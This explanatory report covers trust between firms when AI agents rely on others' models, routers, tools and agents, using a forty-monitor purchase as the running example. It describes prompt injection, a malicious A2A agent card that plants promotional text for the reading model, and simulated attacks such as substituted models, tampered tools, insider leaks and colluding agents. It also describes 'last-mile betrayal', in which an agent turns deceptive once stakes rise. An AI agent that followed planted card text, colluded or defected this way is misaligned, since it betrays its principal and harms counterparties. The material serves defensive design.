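# Trust between firms when an AI agent uses tools and models that others own

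## What a chain across several firms looks like

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a software loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. The agent acts outside the loop by calling tools, which are functions beyond the model such as a search, a database or a payment service. Few firms own every part. The model usually belongs to an AI laboratory, many of the tools belong to other companies, and when the agent negotiates, the agent at the other end works for somebody else. Each company keeps its own records and has its own interests. Trust between firms is the problem of how each company decides which of the others' claims it can safely act on.

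Long chains across several firms are still uncommon. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on talks with people in industry and found that firms mostly use agents for internal work or keep outward-facing ones to narrow tasks. The closest working example they cite is Pactum, a software firm whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers. Having two agents bargain with each other would be a short step beyond current practice, and most of the parts needed already exist.

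### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an employee at a buying firm needs forty monitors and tells the firm's agent to find them for no more than $20,000. The agent orders them from a supplier at $450 each, or $18,000 in all. The buying firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The employee delegated part of that authority to software by giving the instruction.

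The software runs on the buyer's own machines, but the model belongs to a lab, and the buyer reaches it through a router, an intermediary service that forwards requests to one of several model providers. Routers are popular because they put many providers behind one address and switch between them when one fails. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing these services, explains that the router holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in plain text while it handles the request. In the monitor purchase, that includes the $20,000 ceiling and, later, the supplier's offers. The buyer also can't tell from outside whether the text that comes back is exactly what the lab's model produced or a substitute.

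Next the agent needs prices. A language model can only produce text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains. To use a tool, it writes a call with the right parameters, and the surrounding software, which holds the necessary passwords and keys, executes the call. Here the lab's model writes a search for forty monitors, and the buyer's software sends it to a company that runs a product catalogue.

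The search uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the version dated 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. In the blog's sample request, the identity gives the calling software's name and version number, but not the firm or employee using it. The Model Context Protocol architecture page describes a design principle that a tool's server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host, here the buyer's software. The catalogue firm therefore sees a search for monitors but not the budget, unless the model includes it in the search.

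One user request may set off 5 to 20 tool calls (*ToolMinimize*, 2026). Each call can go to a company with its own data policies, which the user never agreed to.

Four parties took part in what looks like a single act, the search for monitors. The lab's model chose the call, the employee asked for the result, the buyer's software held the key, and the catalogue firm received the query. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that choosing an action, requesting the task, holding the credentials and receiving the request may all fall to different parties. A valid key shows the catalogue firm that some software had access, but not whose request the software was carrying out or whether that person had the right to make it.

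The catalogue points to a supplier with a sales agent. The two agents communicate by Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers find and message each other. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The supplier publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The buyer's agent reads the card, sends a message and receives a task with an ID and a status, such as working, completed or rejected. It receives no information about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is deliberate, as an early A2A specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. The supplier benefits because its agent's instructions probably include the lowest price the supplier will accept.

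The agents settle on $450 a monitor. Before it ships, the supplier needs to know that the buyer's agent may commit the buyer to $18,000. This makes the supplier the relying party, the firm that must decide whether to act on another firm's claim. In a careful set-up, the buyer supports the claim with a token, a short digital pass stating what its bearer may do, for whom and until when. (This kind of token is unrelated to the units of text that language models process.) The buyer's system waits until the agents have agreed on the price, then issues a token for $18,000 that is valid only for this supplier and this week, so the supplier never learns of the $20,000 ceiling.

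The supplier puts a digital signature on the quote. Only the holder of the secret key can make this signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The order then includes a hash of the quote, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If someone's copy of the quote later shows a different price, its hash will not match the one in the order.

In the last step, the agent sends the order to a payment firm, which pays the supplier. Card networks have begun to adapt to purchases by agents. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. This helps resolve payment disputes, but it doesn't show any of them what the employee wanted.

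The next table sets out what each firm in the purchase has to go on.

| Firm | What it sees | What it cannot see | What it must accept from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its employee's instruction, its own agent's log, every reply that comes back | Which model answered, how the catalogue firm compiled its prices, the sales agent's instructions | That the router passed on the lab's answer unchanged, that the monitors exist at the listed price, that the sales agent can bind the supplier |
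| Router | The full text of each request and response, with tool results and offers | The buyer's internal approvals, what happens inside the lab | That the buyer's account is in the right hands, that the lab ran the model it named |
| Lab | Requests as the router forwards them, its own model's output | Often the buyer's identity, whether anyone executed the call its model wrote | That the router left the request as the buyer's agent sent it |
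| Catalogue firm | The search and the name of the calling software | The conversation, the budget, the other tools in use | That the caller is what it claims to be, that suppliers' listings are accurate |
| Supplier | The buyer's messages, the token, the order, the payment | The employee's instruction, the ceiling, the buyer's model and tools | That the agent had authority to commit $18,000 |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and credentials | The negotiation, the condition of the goods | That the buyer consented and that a real order lies behind the payment |

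Although the router has by far the widest view, it cannot confirm any of the facts the supplier cares about. It holds a copy of the text, but whether the buyer's finance department would honour that text depends on the buyer's own systems.

### Where one firm's controls stop

Security specialists divide this chain into trust domains. A trust domain is everything (keys, rules, records, software) that one authority can change without another's consent. Li and Xia (2026) stress in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that the boundary between domains depends on who has control, and that a network connection or a call to an outside program does not create one by itself. Two divisions of one company can form two domains if each governs its own keys and records.

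Within its own domain, the buyer can restrict its agent's tools, log every step, require approval above some amount and switch the agent off. These controls don't settle whether the supplier can trust the agent's requests. Li and Xia give the example of an enterprise whose agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a properly authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own system, but not the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent. It also cannot tell whether a tool or a retrieved document changed the task on the way (this is called prompt injection when the agent mistakes such text for an instruction). The enterprise can offer its log as proof, but because the enterprise controls the log, the provider would still have to trust the enterprise's account of events.

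A signature on the log ties the record to whoever holds the key and exposes later changes. As Li and Xia point out, it does not prove that the event happened or that the record is complete. If the supplier's agent signs a statement that forty monitors left the warehouse, the buyer can hold the supplier to that statement but still has no proof that the monitors were shipped.

Each firm records its own agents' activity on its own side of the boundary, and without shared infrastructure nobody can connect the entries when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Suppose the catalogue listed the monitors at $450 and the invoice shows $480. The catalogue may have been out of date, the buyer's agent may have misread an offer, or the supplier may have used a low listing as bait. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies 20 kinds of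 failure, argues that investigators need a log of what happened to tell an honest error from deception. Here, six companies each hold part of the evidence, and at least one may not want to share its part.

The buyer cannot avoid this by inspecting the sales agent, because it has no access to that agent's design, settings or current state. Under A2A, a status of "completed" is the other side's own report. A common message format prevents only some misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver, and since each agent acts on its own reading, neither side sees an error at the time.

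Mistakes are often easy to reverse inside one firm, but not across firms. Once the supplier has allocated stock or shipped the goods, the buyer needs the supplier's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court. All of these take people time, while the agents may have closed the deal in seconds. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example similar to the monitors case. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it commits the company to a sum above the new limit. Although the fault lies entirely within the buyer's own systems, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process because another firm is by then relying on the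 deal.

### Three tiers of shared rules

How much of this a firm can fix depends on the rules it shares with the others. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) explains in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, its public summary of this work, that the controls available depend on how much governance the agents share, whatever their design, task or scale.

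Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The purchase would fit this tier if the monitors were in the buyer's own warehouse and a purchasing agent requested them from a warehouse agent run by the same firm. The firm could read both logs, test the two agents together and cancel the transfer if it went wrong. A firm can leave this tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with people at a supplier or customer becomes a different kind of system as soon as those people start using an agent.

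The tiers rank links between agents, so they aren't enough to judge a whole chain. When a vendor runs the model behind a firm's agent, Reid and colleagues treat the firm and vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the arrangement can still count as singular governance. But the router in the warehouse version reads as much text as before, and could alter as much. The buyer therefore has to assess the router and the lab separately, whatever the tier.

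Reid and colleagues classify a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement as *federated governance*. In this arrangement, several organisations keep control of their own agents and accept a common framework, which either the participants draw up or a mediator such as a marketplace imposes. The framework has an agreement layer, with obligations and a way to settle disputes, and a technical layer, with message formats and perhaps a shared identity system. If the buyer and the monitor supplier both trade on a marketplace that gives each side two days to cancel, the employee who spots a wrong order on Tuesday morning can stop it without a lawsuit. Neither firm is automatically entitled to read the other's logs, but the agreement can require both to produce them.

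In *open environments* no such framework exists. The buyer's agent finds the supplier through a web search or a public registry, and no authority vouches for either party. Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A firm can still operate by restricting its agent, for instance by letting it collect quotes while a person places the order. Or it can give the agent wider powers but have it deal only with counterparties it can verify follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on identity registries and reputation systems that Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature.

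A single purchase may involve two tiers. The buyer's agent could negotiate with an approved supplier under contract while collecting a competing quote from an agent it has never dealt with. Each firm decides which tier to work in. It may limit its agent to approved suppliers even if the agent can deal with unknown ones, and for $18,000 of ordinary office equipment, the approved suppliers may well be enough.

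### How doubt adds up

Each party in the chain may be quite dependable and the chain still disappoint. Count six links: the buyer's own agent, the router, the lab's model, the catalogue tool, the supplier's agent and the payment firm. Assume for the sake of the sum that each behaves as claimed in 99% of purchases, that failures are independent, and that any one failure spoils the order. The chance that all six hold is then

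0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941,

or about 94%. Roughly one order in seventeen goes wrong somewhere. To bring the whole chain up to 99%, each link would have to reach about 99.83%. Extra steps make matters worse quickly. If the agent calls the catalogue twenty times instead of once, and every call carries its own 1% risk, there are 25 links and the figure falls to about 78%.

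The firms are probably not independent, because they are likely to share suppliers. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use the same few commercial models. The monitor supplier's agent may run on the same lab's model as the buyer's agent, perhaps through the same router.

Sharing parts between links does not lower the 94%, and may even raise it. With six links at 99%, the chance that everything works is between 94%, if no two failures ever coincide, and 99%, if they always do, and shared parts tend to make failures coincide. But the failures then cluster in time. A faulty model update can spoil every order that passes through it on the same afternoon, at many firms, when a buyer who had planned for one bad order in seventeen expected them to be spread over the year.

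The greater damage is to checking. Suppose the buyer has a second model review each order, and each model errs on 1% of orders. If their errors are independent, both get the same order wrong about once in 10,000. If they share blind spots, this may happen as often as once in 100, and the review then catches none of the first model's errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A check that compared the two answers would accept those errors as correct.

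Agents at different firms can also make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent both read a delivery date of 5/11 as 5 November when the employee meant 11 May, their agreement looks like an independent check by each company. The buyer cannot easily judge how much weight to give that agreement, because A2A does not disclose which model the seller's agent uses. To find out, the buyer would have to make disclosure a condition of the contract.

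## Deciding which claims need outside evidence

Neither the buyer nor the supplier in the monitor purchase can check everything the other firms tell it. The first step in setting up a chain is therefore to list the claims each firm relies on and pick out those that need evidence from outside the firm making them. Li and Xia propose doing this by sorting single claims, each of which a named party must accept or reject across a boundary between trust domains. They avoid broad headings such as "identity" because one heading can cover both matters a firm can settle alone and matters it can't. For example, the buyer's software can check its own agent's login without outside help, but the supplier has to recognise the same agent without access to the buyer's keys or staff list.

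### Writing a claim down

Li and Xia record seven things about each claim. The next table shows them for the claim that matters most to the supplier, which is that the buyer's agent is allowed to commit the buyer to $18,000.

| Field | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The buying firm, whose system signs the token |
| Subject and action | The buyer's agent, acting for the buying firm, orders forty monitors for $18,000 |
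| Relying party | The supplier |
| Boundary | Between buyer and supplier, where the order arrives |
| Dependencies | The buyer's key and approval, the token and its current status, the quote, the supplier's own record of the order |
| Adverse condition | The buyer cancelled the token an hour before the order arrived, or somebody sent the same order twice |
| Means of checking | The supplier checks the signature, the limits and the token's status when the order arrived; disagreements go to the contract's dispute procedure |

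The adverse condition is easy to leave out because the supplier can usually confirm the token in a moment. Filling it in makes the two firms agree beforehand whether the supplier will refuse the order, hold it, or accept it up to some smaller amount when the buyer's status service is down. Timing matters too. If the order arrives on Wednesday and the buyer cancels the token on Thursday, a supplier that checks on Friday will find a cancelled token, although the order may have been valid. Li and Xia therefore want the status at the time of the event, with the status at the time of checking recorded separately.

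A single order can need several such tables because different firms rely on different claims. The payment firm relies on the buyer's consent to a transfer of $18,000 and doesn't need the delivery terms. Trying to name who relies on a claim can also show that the claim matters little. The catalogue firm lists the monitors at $450, but the buyer commits its money based on the supplier's signed quote, so the accuracy of the listing can be a low priority.

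### Three conditions

Li and Xia then put each claim through a test. A claim needs evidence that works across domains if all of the following hold:

1. Its validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one domain controls.
2. At least one party must rely on it without letting the firm that produced the claim also have the only say over the evidence.
3. The relying party must still be able to check it, or get a ruling on it, after a revocation, a failure, conflicting records or a dispute.

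The agent's authority to spend $18,000 meets all three conditions. The buyer controls the delegation, while the supplier controls the stock and the rules about whose orders to accept. The supplier can't leave the buyer as sole judge, since a buyer who found the monitors cheaper elsewhere could deny having authorized the order. The claim also has to hold up if the buyer cancels the token or somebody replays the order. Li and Xia reach the same conclusion for a company's agent that calls an outside provider's tool.

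The buyer does not need outside evidence that the purchase complied with its own spending policy, because it wrote the policy, runs the software that applies it and keeps the log. If the policy changes halfway through the purchase, the buyer can work out from its own records which version applied. This conclusion holds only when the buyer itself relies on the claim. If an insurer later wants proof that the firm enforces its spending limits, that is a new claim with a new relying party, and the need for outside evidence must be assessed again.

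The router's claim that it relayed the lab's answer unchanged passes the test. The claim involves two domains, because its truth depends on both what the lab's model produced and what the router did with it. The buyer has good reason to want more than the router's word, because a router that swapped in a cheaper model would also be the firm reporting that it hadn't. The claim may come up again weeks later, if the agent ordered the wrong monitors and the lab and the router blame each other.

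In Li and Xia's borderline case, a buyer gives an outside auditor an extract from its agent's log and claims that the extract faithfully represents the purchase. Whether this claim needs outside evidence depends on the purpose of the audit, even if the wording stays the same. If the auditor only wants to know whether the buyer follows its own logging procedure, and has agreed to work from the buyer's records, one domain holds everything relevant. If the auditor wants to know whether the agent ignored a cheaper offer, the rival supplier's records become relevant too, because the extract may omit that offer.

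A claim that passes needs records and rules that both sides can interpret, though passing doesn't make it true. Li and Xia would gather the records in an "evidence envelope". Firms don't need a central service or a public ledger, and they need nothing new if their existing tokens, logs and contracts already cover the case.

The test works better for removing claims than for ranking the ones that remain. Almost anything one firm tells another will pass if the analyst imagines a bad enough dispute, and under the second condition the relying party decides how much independence it needs. For example, a supplier selling the same buyer a $12 cable could reasonably take the buyer's word.

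Li and Xia's method is also an untried conceptual design, with no prototype or experiment. They developed the conditions and the worked cases in the same analysis, and no independent coders sorted the same claims to test agreement. Analysts at the buyer and the supplier might well disagree about the auditor's extract. Li and Xia propose an evaluation in which several checkers would judge identical evidence, but they report no results. The seven fields are still a useful checklist, though a firm that uses them can't estimate how many important claims it will miss.

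### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose the buyer has arranged to pay once the supplier confirms dispatch. The supplier's system sends a signed notice that forty monitors have left the warehouse, but an intruder has tampered with the supplier's stock software, and only thirty have left. Li and Xia distinguish six easily confused questions about such a statement.

| Question | What it settles | The dispatch notice |
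|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether the statement comes from its named issuer | Yes, the signature matches the supplier's key |
| Integrity | Whether anyone has altered it since | No alteration |
| Agreed meaning | Whether it follows definitions that both sides share | Yes, both firms define "dispatched" as handed to the carrier |
| Acceptability under policy | Whether the relying party's rules allow it to accept such a statement for this purpose | Yes, the buyer's rules accept notices from approved suppliers |
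| Sufficiency | Whether the evidence is enough for this decision | Doubtful, since the only source is the firm awaiting payment |
| Legal effect | What follows under the contract or the law | The contract decides, for instance by leaving the risk with the supplier until delivery |

The notice does well on the first four questions but is still wrong by ten monitors. Li and Xia use the term *evidence laundering* for making a false account look like proof by giving it a correct signature and a tidy format. A compromised system can invent an event, as here, leave out a record that contradicts its account, or give different accounts to different parties. For example, the supplier's system might promise the same forty monitors to two buyers and send each a properly signed reservation. Neither buyer would notice until they compared their reservations or the monitors failed to arrive.

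*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) maps mechanisms such as hashes, signatures and sequence references to the properties each can support, and states the trust assumptions behind them. It also separates the agents that do the work from those that produce evidence and those that audit it. This separation can help a firm catch its own mistakes, but if the supplier runs all of these agents, the buyer still has only the supplier's account.

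When a claim passes the three-condition test, Li and Xia require support beyond the producer's own signature, and stronger support when the decision has higher stakes. This support can be evidence from a party the producer doesn't control, such as a receipt from the carrier. It can also be a working way to challenge the claim that preserves the conflicting records, or the judgment of a qualified assessor who states what they examined, what they assumed and the limits of their assessment.

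The carrier's receipt helps only if the carrier counted the boxes. If the driver copied "40" from the supplier's label, the buyer has two signed records, but both figures come from the supplier. Even a proper count doesn't show what is in the boxes, and if the carrier and the supplier collude, their records can match and still be false.

A checker also needs more answers than yes and no. Li and Xia's proposed evaluation allows four: accept the claim for this purpose, reject it, mark it uncertain, or pass it to whoever settles disputes. A correctly signed statement may receive any of them. Marking the dispatch notice uncertain would be enough to hold the payment until the carrier confirms the count.

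### Where trust can come from

Outside evidence reduces how much a firm has to take on trust, but a buyer that asks for the carrier's receipt still has to trust the carrier. Reid and colleagues describe trust as a stance that one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that would justify it. They distinguish three grounds for trust: direct knowledge of the counterparty, a third party's word, and inference from past behaviour.

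A company has direct knowledge of the agents it deploys itself. The buyer set its own agent's tools and limits and can read its log. It may also know the supplier well after ten years of dealing with the same sales manager, but that knowledge is of a person and a firm. If the supplier installed a sales agent last month, the buyer knows very little about how the agent behaves, and the supplier may not know much more.

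When the buyer doesn't know enough about the supplier directly, a third party can vouch for it. Reid and colleagues associate this ground for trust with federated governance. If a marketplace does the vouching, the buyer should write down the marketplace's claim in the same seven fields, because a general assurance often covers less than it seems to. For example, the marketplace may have confirmed that the supplier is a registered company, but not that the supplier's agent may sell forty monitors at $450.

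In an open environment, only past behaviour is left, and Reid and colleagues consider it weak evidence because a hostile agent can manipulate it. In what they call "last-mile betrayal", an agent deals honestly until the stakes are high enough, then defects. Even an honest record proves less than people tend to assume. A supplier that spoils 6% of its orders still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing fifty in a row without a fault (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). If those fifty orders were for $30 keyboards, they are even weaker evidence about an $18,000 order, where cheating pays better. Reputation systems pool such histories across many firms but don't remove this difficulty.

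In practice a firm will combine different grounds for trust. The buyer can rely on what it knows directly about its own agent, accept a marketplace's confirmation of the supplier's legal identity, and give past behaviour some weight when deciding how large a first order to risk.

### What a check is worth

Reid and colleagues treat risk as depending on a harm's likelihood and severity, so the same failure can justify strict controls in one deployment and almost none in another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand tasks to one another, also considers how hard a result is to verify and whether it can be undone. It describes a "complexity floor" below which the overhead of negotiating, contracting and checking exceeds the value of the task.

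Some invented figures show how a firm might apply this. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 0.5% chance that an $18,000 order is unauthorised, and that it would lose the full amount if so. Its expected loss is

0.005 × $18,000 = $90 per order.

A check that catches 80% of unauthorised orders prevents 0.8 × $90 = $72 of this on average. It is worth a little less than that to the supplier because checks also stop good orders. If this one wrongly holds up 2% of them, and each takes $100 of staff time, false alarms cost about $2 an order, so the supplier should pay no more than about $70 for the check.

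A second check is worth less than the first. The first check leaves $18 of expected loss, so a second that catches 80% of the remainder is worth at most $14.40. It is worth even less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the 0.5%. Firms have little history of agents buying from agents, and the figure would change as soon as thieves took an interest. But the supplier can turn the sum round. If the check costs $10 an order and catches 80% of bad orders, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a bad order exceeds

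$10 ÷ (0.8 × $18,000) ≈ 0.07%,

or about one order in 1,440. The supplier doesn't need a precise estimate to decide whether its risk is above or below that. For the $12 cable, a 0.5% risk gives an expected loss of six cents, and no check that involves a person could be worth making.

Reversibility affects the calculation as much as price does. If the supplier holds orders for two days and the buyer usually spots mistakes within that time, a bad order may cost only $300 in handling, which cuts the expected loss from $90 to $1.50. The delay may be a better choice than the check, provided the buyer can wait for its monitors. Contract terms can also reduce the loss, for example by making the buyer liable for whatever its agent signs.

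Claims that are hard to check need different treatment. The buyer can confirm the agreed price instantly by comparing hashes of the quote, but confirming that its agent got a good deal could take a purchasing officer all morning. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until each piece has a result that somebody can verify. Here the buyer might require three quotes from approved suppliers and check that the agent chose the cheapest one that met the specification. These requirements replace a vague claim with ones that software can test, though meeting them doesn't prove that the deal was good.

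A supplier that looks only at its average loss can miss the risk of a ruinous one. If a thief uses a stolen key to place 200 such orders in one afternoon, the supplier faces $3.6 million of losses at once, which may put a small firm out of business. A rule that checks only large orders is also easy to avoid. If the supplier checks everything above $5,000, a thief can order the forty monitors in four lots of ten, at $4,500 a lot. The supplier would do better to set the threshold on each buyer's running total.

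The firm that pays for a check may not be the one that benefits from it, which Li and Xia expect to slow adoption. In the monitor purchase, the buyer has to build the system that issues and cancels tokens, while the supplier avoids most of the $90. If the system costs the buyer $30,000 and saves the supplier $60 an order after all running costs, the savings cover the cost of building it after 500 orders. But those savings go to the supplier, so the buyer has little reason to start unless the supplier offers something in return, such as a lower price.

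## Checking whose agent is calling

The supplier's other checks are of little use if it doesn't know whose agent it is dealing with. For example, a token for $18,000 gives no protection if an impostor sent it. The buyer's agent and the supplier's sales agent therefore each need to check whom the other represents before they discuss monitors. Both follow much the same steps.

### A first contact, step by step

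The buyer's agent opens with a request and a credential, a signed statement in which an issuer links a public key to an agent of the buying firm. The matching secret key stays on the buyer's machines. The credential may be a certificate like the one used by Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, which holds the agent's identifier, organisation and role, the issuer, the validity period and the issuer's signature. The supplier's software then makes five checks:

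1. It checks the issuer's signature, which shows that nobody has changed the firm's name or the key since the issuer signed.
2. It checks that it accepts this issuer, and that the issuer may vouch for this firm. A carrier's certificate authority should not be able to create an agent for the buyer.
3. It checks that the certificate has not expired.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate, for example after a theft.
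5. It checks that the caller holds the secret key. The agent signs its request, and the supplier tests that signature with the public key in the certificate.

The fifth check matters because a certificate is not secret. The buyer's agent shows it to every firm it deals with, and any of them could keep a copy. The signed request should also contain something new, such as a random number from the supplier, so that an eavesdropper cannot resend an old request.

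Many agents skip this step and carry a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. In the monitor purchase, a bearer token that ended up in the model's prompt would also reach the router, whose staff could then pose as the buyer. They could not use a token tied to a key unless they also had the key. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an existing method for tying tokens to keys. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

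### Six designs and whom they ask the supplier to trust

The main designs use similar signatures but differ in who vouches for the agent.

| Design | Who vouches for the buyer's agent | What the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of company certificate authorities | The buyer's own authority | That it holds the buyer's real public key, and that the buyer guards the secret one |
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | A service in the buyer's computing systems | The buyer's systems and the people who administer them |
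| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Any outside issuer, such as an auditor or marketplace | The issuer's checks, and the method for finding its public key |
| Signed A2A agent card | The firm that publishes the card | That the signing key belongs to that firm, and that its description is honest |
| Signed web request | The operator of the calling software | That the key belongs to that operator |
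| Agent directory (NANDA) | The issuers of the agent's listed credentials | Those issuers, and the directory that points to them |

In a federation, the buyer and the supplier exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities once, and each then issues certificates to its own agents. This suits firms that already have a contract. It becomes laborious when any firm may deal with any other, since eight firms need 28 exchanges and a thousand need 499,500. A central operator could distribute the keys instead, but every member would have to trust the operator's list.

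SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives short-lived identities to workloads (running programs). The buyer's systems recognise the purchasing software when it starts and issue it a credential, so nobody has to store a password in it. Nguyen and Husain point out that SPIFFE's designers did not have agents in mind. An agent's behaviour depends on its model and instructions, and both can change while the program keeps its identity.

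A decentralised identifier lets the agent's owner prove control of a name without a central registry. Anyone can create one, so the supplier learns little until it sees a verifiable credential, which is a set of signed claims about the holder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a regulator or a model auditor as possible issuers. The buyer's agent might present one credential showing that the firm is on a company register and another for its membership of a marketplace. A credential can also describe the agent's abilities. The sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use, but the supplier can't tell from that score whether the agent is allowed to order monitors.

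*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype in which agents exchange such credentials when they first meet. The exchange was technically feasible, but it showed limitations when an agent's language model alone controlled the security steps. The supplier should run the five checks in ordinary software and give the model only the result.

The buyer learns about the sales agent from that agent's card. A2A makes signatures on cards optional, and the card includes free text that goes straight into the buyer's model. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Firms may also share cards privately or through registries, so the number in use is probably higher. Two people read all 310 and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one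 as malicious. The malicious card contained the claim that an agent called Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain crypto tools, and a signature would have confirmed only who wrote it.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker that tests a card's format, applies fixed rules and uses a separate language model to judge the text. The best judge overall, GPT-5.5, caught 25 of the 28 doubtful cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones. On 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards, detection ranged from 26% to 92% depending on the judge. These tests cover only what a card contains, and an agent whose card looks legitimate can still misbehave once the buyer calls it. A buyer dealing with approved suppliers can avoid much of the problem by having its software read only the address and login method from the card, so that the free text never reaches the model.

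Web Bot Auth, a request-signing scheme under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets an automated visitor to a website prove cryptographically which software it is. The catalogue firm could use it to tell the buyer's agent from an unknown scraper, but the signature would not show whom the agent was working for or what that person had allowed.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes the NANDA index, a directory for finding agents and their credentials. Each entry is 120 bytes or less, so it holds little more than the agent's identifier and links. A supplier that looks up a buyer's agent would follow a link to AgentFacts, a longer signed document that lists the agent's addresses, abilities and credentials. The supplier would then check who issued the credentials and whether they are still valid. Large companies can keep their own registries and have the index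 point to them. A third party can host a copy of the AgentFacts document to hide who is looking up which agent.

Raskar and colleagues aim to cancel credentials in under a second and propose credentials that last less than five minutes. A short lifetime alone doesn't make cancellation that fast. If a thief steals the key one minute after the buyer's agent receives a five-minute credential, the thief can place orders for the remaining four minutes unless the supplier checks a current list of cancelled credentials. Raskar and colleagues rate their privacy protections and handling of fast-changing addresses as only partly specified.

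### A test of the whole procedure

Nguyen and Husain have gone furthest in testing how much these checks help. They simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and a team of five agents handling university work such as admissions and financial aid. All requests passed through a checkpoint outside the language model. It had four layers that could block a request:

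- *Identity* requires a signature from the agent's key.
- *Trust* checks the certificate, its issuer and its dates, and whether the partner organisation is still in good standing.
- *Attestation* compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version.
- *Policy* checks each database call, for instance by refusing changes that another organisation requested.

A fifth layer recorded allowed actions in a signed log.

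The attack tests used two of the eight organisations, and most attacks took place inside one of them. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks in five wordings each, and ran each wording three times on each of five small or older models, for 75 trials per attack. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows the percentage stopped.

| Attack | No defence | All four layers | Layer aimed at it |
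|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | Identity |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53 | 100 | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 100 | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 100 | Trust |
| Authority vouching for another organisation | 75 | 100 | Trust |
| Substituted model | 0 | 100 | Attestation |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 100 | Attestation |
| Altered instructions | 27 | 100 | Attestation |
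| Repeated transaction | 15 | 75 | Policy |
| Forbidden change to another organisation's records | 15 | 71 | Policy |
| Insider exporting records in bulk | 96 | 81 | Policy, in part |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44 | 67 | None |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 | None |
| Collusion between offices | 31 | 32 | None, but the log flags it |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 49% with Identity, 61% with Trust, 76% with Attestation and 84% with Policy. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of these values from how the checks work. For the expired certificate, the wrongly vouching authority and the altered instructions, they ran only the undefended system and the layer that stops the attack. Across the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

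The jumps to 100% are convincing, since fixed code made the decision and neither the model nor the wording could change it. Smaller changes are weak evidence, because Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, and no layer explains the insider attack's fall from 96% to 81%. Some early scores may be for empty replies from failed model calls, and four of the five judges were also models under test.

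Two of the Trust results need careful reading. Nguyen and Husain call the second attack in the table a stolen certificate, but the test used a certificate from an authority outside the federation. They argue that a thief with a genuine certificate but no secret key would fail the signature check, but they didn't test this. A thief with both would pass until somebody revoked the certificate. The compromised partner was easy to stop because the system had already revoked it. In practice, a firm may take days to discover that a thief controls a partner's systems.

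The checks did not noticeably disrupt ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without them and 92% with them, in 90 trials per condition. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with a model call lasting a second or more. But the rule against changing another organisation's records would also block the monitor purchase, because placing an order adds an entry to the supplier's books. Firms that trade with each other need a rule that depends on what the buyer has authorised.

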